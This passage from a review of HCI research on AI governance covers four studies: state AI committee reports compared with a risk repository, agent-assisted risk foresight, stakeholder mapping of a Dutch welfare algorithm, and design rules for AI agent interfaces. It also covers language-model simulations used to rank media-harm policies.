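Feng and colleagues planned to invite all attendees to help build a public repository of goals, research questions and resources, and perhaps to publish a report. They also promised recordings of the panel and keynote, and an online check-in after three months to finish the repository. The workshop's website hosts the papers by Mehrotra and colleagues, Herrmann, and Følstad and Brandtzaeg. No repository, report, recording or account of the check-in appears to be public.

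Widder, one of the nine organisers, and four other researchers proposed a separate meet-up for CHI 2026. In *How Could AI Supply Chain Research Shape HCI Inquiries And Vice-Versa?*, Cha, Widder and colleagues (2026) want HCI to study the chain of companies, workers and infrastructure behind an AI system as well as the person using it. One of their examples is a farm that monitors its animals with AI. The farmer has to keep paying a subscription to maintain the cameras in the barn, and may have to rebuild the barn to fit them, possibly making it worse for the animals. A designer who studied only the farmer's screen would miss this. For governance, tracing the chain could show where to act, which on the farm might be the subscription contract.

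## Research on the four challenges since the workshop

Researchers have since studied all four challenges. Some wrote the agenda or cite it, and others came to the same problems independently.

### The risks that American states foresee

While federal AI policy changed direction, many American states set up committees to study the technology. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) ran up to 64 searches for each state and found that 31 had such a committee and 18 had published a report. The study cites the agenda, and Katharina Reinecke co-wrote both. The study is a partial answer to the complaint that HCI reacts to policy too late, because many states are still working out their rules.

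Fifteen of the 18 committees gave responsible governance as a motive, 11 gave economic growth and ten gave better government services. To see how the reports weighed benefits against risks, the researchers scored both in nine sectors. Benefits and risks each got zero points if a report left them out, one for a passing mention and two for real discussion, so each could total at most 36 per sector across the 18 reports. In government services, benefits scored 30 and risks 21. In health, benefits scored 23 and risks 17. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture.

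Migineishvili and colleagues then compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 700 risks from 65 earlier documents into 24 kinds. They counted how many reports and how many documents mentioned each kind, however briefly. The table gives ten of the results.

| Risk | Documents in the repository | Committee reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
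| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 32% | 27% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
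| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |

There were only 18 reports, so 50 per cent is nine reports and 5 per cent is one. The committees were about as likely as researchers to mention discrimination and false information. They were much more likely to mention software that works worse for some groups, which they often blamed on biased training data. Across all 24 kinds of risk, the two sets of documents differed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.015). The cutoff for single risks was looser, and a few of the 24 would probably meet it by chance alone. The widest gap, 48 percentage points, was over AI with its own goals and is unlikely to be due to chance.

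The mismatch does not show that the policymakers are wrong. The repository's documents were written to classify AI risks, so they name more of them than the policymakers' reports, which also have to cover jobs, schools and state purchasing and are sometimes only five pages long. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and write that neither side has an ideal perspective. A count of mentions also does not measure how likely or serious a risk is. If researchers borrow from one another's lists, a minor risk can appear in half the literature.

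The repository is also a questionable proxy for HCI, because it draws on several fields and the worry about AI with its own goals comes mainly from AI safety research. States may also have good reasons for their priorities. A state legislature can pass a law on biased hiring software but has little authority over weapons, and Vermont's committee reported in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The committees may still have been wrong to ignore some of these risks, but showing that would require evidence about each one.

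The reports' own faults are better grounds for criticism. Many call for rules on "high-risk" AI or protection against "misuse" without defining either term, and several mainly recommend collecting more data or forming another committee. A legislator could do little with such advice, whatever the academic literature contained.

In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) tested a method for foreseeing more of the consequences of AI. Their study arose independently of the agenda and does not cite it. They chose four uses of AI, including a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. For each use, six AI agents with different attitudes to AI listed the immediate consequences, then the consequences of those, and finally the effects on society.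 For three of the four uses, the researchers compared the results with those of 42 experts and 42 laypeople who did the same exercise, some of them with AI help.

Expert raters judged 93 per cent of the risks the agents listed to be systemic, meaning that they could spread widely through society. For risks listed by people working without AI, the share was half or less in every case but one. However, raters thought the risks people listed were more likely to happen and more severe. Seven specialists reviewed the agents' lists for the three less mature uses and added 19 risks, including that a child might tell the toy about abuse and no adult would hear of it. The agents named no environmental risks.

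The agents' lead may be partly due to wording, since their instructions defined systemic effects and the raters had a similar definition. The ratings also measure how convincing a risk sounds, and nobody can yet check a forecast about an app that does not exist. Fröhling and colleagues sensibly suggest using agents to draft a long list of risks and people to judge and extend it.

### Finding out who can correct a welfare tool

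Even with a good list of risks, a city needs to know who can act on them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in a Dutch city whose caseworkers use a program called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies the written law as explicit rules and makes a recommendation, but the caseworker decides. The city describes Avola in a public algorithm register, which covers 18 systems in use. The study does not cite the agenda, but Dobbe, the keynote speaker in Yokohama, is a co-author, and the study applies the system-safety methods he recommended there.

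Of the eight participants, four worked for the city, two for a municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and two for civil society organisations. Two people from each group joined the mapping workshops. The researchers gave them a large printed map of Avola and the bodies around it, based mainly on the register, and a worksheet with 11 questions. Participants spent 40 minutes correcting the map individually and another 40 comparing notes.

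Each group added what it knew from its own work. The city's staff added the aldermen to the map, who commission both Avola and the register and rely on risk assessments when they approve a system. The civil society staff added complaint routes missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked whether the risk assessments still applied to the current version of the software. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them remarked that the meeting between resident and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

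The researchers merged the six maps for a safety analysis that works backwards from a loss, such as wrongly denied benefits. They looked for points where someone could have prevented the loss and asked how each safeguard might fail. In one scenario, Avola uses out-of-date personal data and a caseworker trusts its recommendation, so an eligible person gets nothing. The person complains, and the city handles the complaint as a single case. Unless someone looks for patterns across complaints, nobody asks the developer to fix the fault. The ombudsman cannot check how the software applies the law because the city's documents mention "legal tests" without describing them. A campaign group that wants to go to court has no error figures to use as evidence.

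This comes close to meeting the identifying challenge, because it shows several places to act and who controls each. For example, the city could start counting errors across complaints, and the aldermen could refuse to approve a system without those counts. The study does not report that either happened, or that the city changed the register. It did make the map fuller and change the researchers' understanding of what could go wrong. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights.

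It is also unclear how much of the result came from participation. Some of the most revealing evidence came from an internal impact assessment that the city let the researchers read. Asked how it measured Avola's errors, the city had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The public could learn from the register only that an assessment existed. An expert with access to the same document might have found much of this without a workshop, but the study did not compare the two approaches.

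Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) warn in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* that participation can also do harm by reproducing the imbalances its organisers hope to correct. They take this premise from earlier research, not from the 26 articles they selected for their review. People with little time, money or literacy are seldom included, and organisers often ask for comments only after they have made the main decisions. Suresh, one of the agenda's authors, and others describe a further limit with general-purpose models, which they call a "participatory ceiling". A developer who wants one model to suit almost everyone can't let any one community shape it very much.

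New Jersey's AI committee is an example of such an imbalance. The committee said in its report that the state should give priority to underserved communities, but Migineishvili and colleagues counted 19 people from industry, 11 from academia and three from civic groups among the 35 outsiders who informed it.

The Dutch workshops were better balanced, but the warning applies to them too. The city was already using Avola, and the participants had no power to change it. No welfare applicant or caseworker took part. De Troya and colleagues defend inviting intermediaries because they have the expertise to challenge a city and already act for residents. That is reasonable, since few people short of money would want to spend three hours on a diagram of public administration. But the ombudsman's staff, who handle residents' complaints, found the map poorly suited to their work. The method got less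 from them than from the other participants, so it may miss what matters most to applicants.

### Rules for what an AI agent shows its user

Feng and Pang took up the design challenge themselves, for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), Feng, Kim, Pang and colleagues propose that regulators set requirements for the screens and controls through which people use agents. Most earlier proposals dealt with parts that users never see, such as identity numbers for agents or monitors that detect malicious instructions. The researchers examined 22 existing agent systems, identified the interface elements that matter most for communication between person and agent, and grouped them into six design patterns that a regulator could require.

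One of these patterns is memory that the user can edit. Suppose an agent that renews a woman's housing benefit every month has stored that she lives alone, and then her son moves back in. If she can open the agent's memory, she can correct the entry before the next claim goes out. Otherwise, the agent may repeat the false statement every month, and she may have to repay the money. A rule requiring this interface would also force the developer to change the underlying system, storing memories in a form that people can read and making sure that the agent acts on the corrected version rather than an old copy.

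This makes the interface attractive to regulate, because an inspector can check much of it without access to the model. The patterns are also technically feasible, since they come from existing products, but trials with users would be needed to show that they prevent harm. The woman has to know that the memory exists and think to look at it. Office employees also need time for such checks, as Herrmann argued about oversight in general. Interface rules do little to govern agents that work mostly with other agents and rarely show people anything.

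How much an interface has to show depends on how much the agent does alone. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role, from lowest to highest autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that developers should choose the level deliberately, as a decision separate from the agent's capability.

### Judging policies by the stories they change

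Trials of a policy are slow and expensive, so governments need a way to choose which policies to try. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to extend laypeople's judgements to far more policies than people could assess themselves. None of the four authors worked on the agenda, and the study continues their own experiments from 2024.

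They considered three harms that generative AI might do through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For each, they had three short stories written by GPT-4 and set about five years in the future. Laypeople in earlier studies had read these stories and proposed remedies, such as "News publishers should be transparent about any use of AI in stories." The 31 proposals for political manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways.

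To test a combination of measures, the researchers have a model rewrite the stories as if those measures were in force. A second model, prompted to imitate lay readers, rates the original and rewritten stories from 1 to 5 for severity and for magnitude (how many people the harm affects). The reduction in harm is 0.65 times the fall in severity plus 0.35 times the fall in magnitude.

Each combination then gets an overall score:

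Score = α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

The researchers estimated the costs themselves and took public support from laypeople's ratings of each proposal. They put these quantities on a common scale, and the user chooses the weights α, β and γ. Two billion combinations are too many to test, so a genetic algorithm searches for good ones. It starts with random combinations, favours those with high scores, mixes them and makes small random changes. It repeats this until the scores stop improving. The algorithm may miss the best combination, and separate runs often ended with different combinations.

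The choice of weights made a large difference to the number of measures but a smaller one to the predicted benefit.

| What the score took into account | Average number of measures | Fall in severity | Fall in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and public support equally | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| Harm and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| Harm and public support equally | 7 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |

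Going from three measures to 11 lowered severity by only another 0.09 points. The extra measures may add little, or a story of a few hundred words may be too short to show their effect.

The experts also had more power than the weights alone gave them. If any one of the four authors judged a proposal legally or technically impossible, the search excluded it whenever cost had any weight. This rule removed labels on AI-generated social media posts, which the authors considered technically infeasible, and legal action against news organisations that spread fake news. There are good reasons for such a veto, especially where free speech is at stake, but it limits laypeople to the options that experts leave them. Barnett and colleagues recommend that governments using the method recruit a suitable expert panel and consult a representative sample of the people affected.

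The researchers asked 109 Americans to rate 18 stories and compared their ratings with the model's. The correlation was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 would be a perfect match. The match for severity is fairly close, but with only 18 stories the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. People also agreed little with each other. On an earlier set of 234 stories, agreement between raters averaged only 0.07, where 0 means no more than chance. The model's ratings therefore resemble those of an average reader and may match those of few actual readers. The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups, though they tested only broad ones.

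The correlations show that the model can distinguish a more severe story from a less severe one, but the policy score depends on how far a rating falls when a story changes. A model could rank stories well by severity and still produce falls that are too large or too small. The researchers repeated the ratings with two Claude models, which gave lower scores overall but similar falls. This agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be.

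All the effects in the table are predictions. The model that rewrites a story determines how well the policy works in it, and a second model estimates how much improvement a reader would perceive. Barnett and colleagues state that this is perceived, not actual, harm reduction. They did not observe any newsroom that had adopted one of the measures. Measuring an effect would require, for instance, surveying how often readers are misled by publishers that start disclosing their use of AI and by similar publishers that do not. The simulation, which costs $60 to $180 and takes a couple of days per run, could help researchers choose which policies to test this way.
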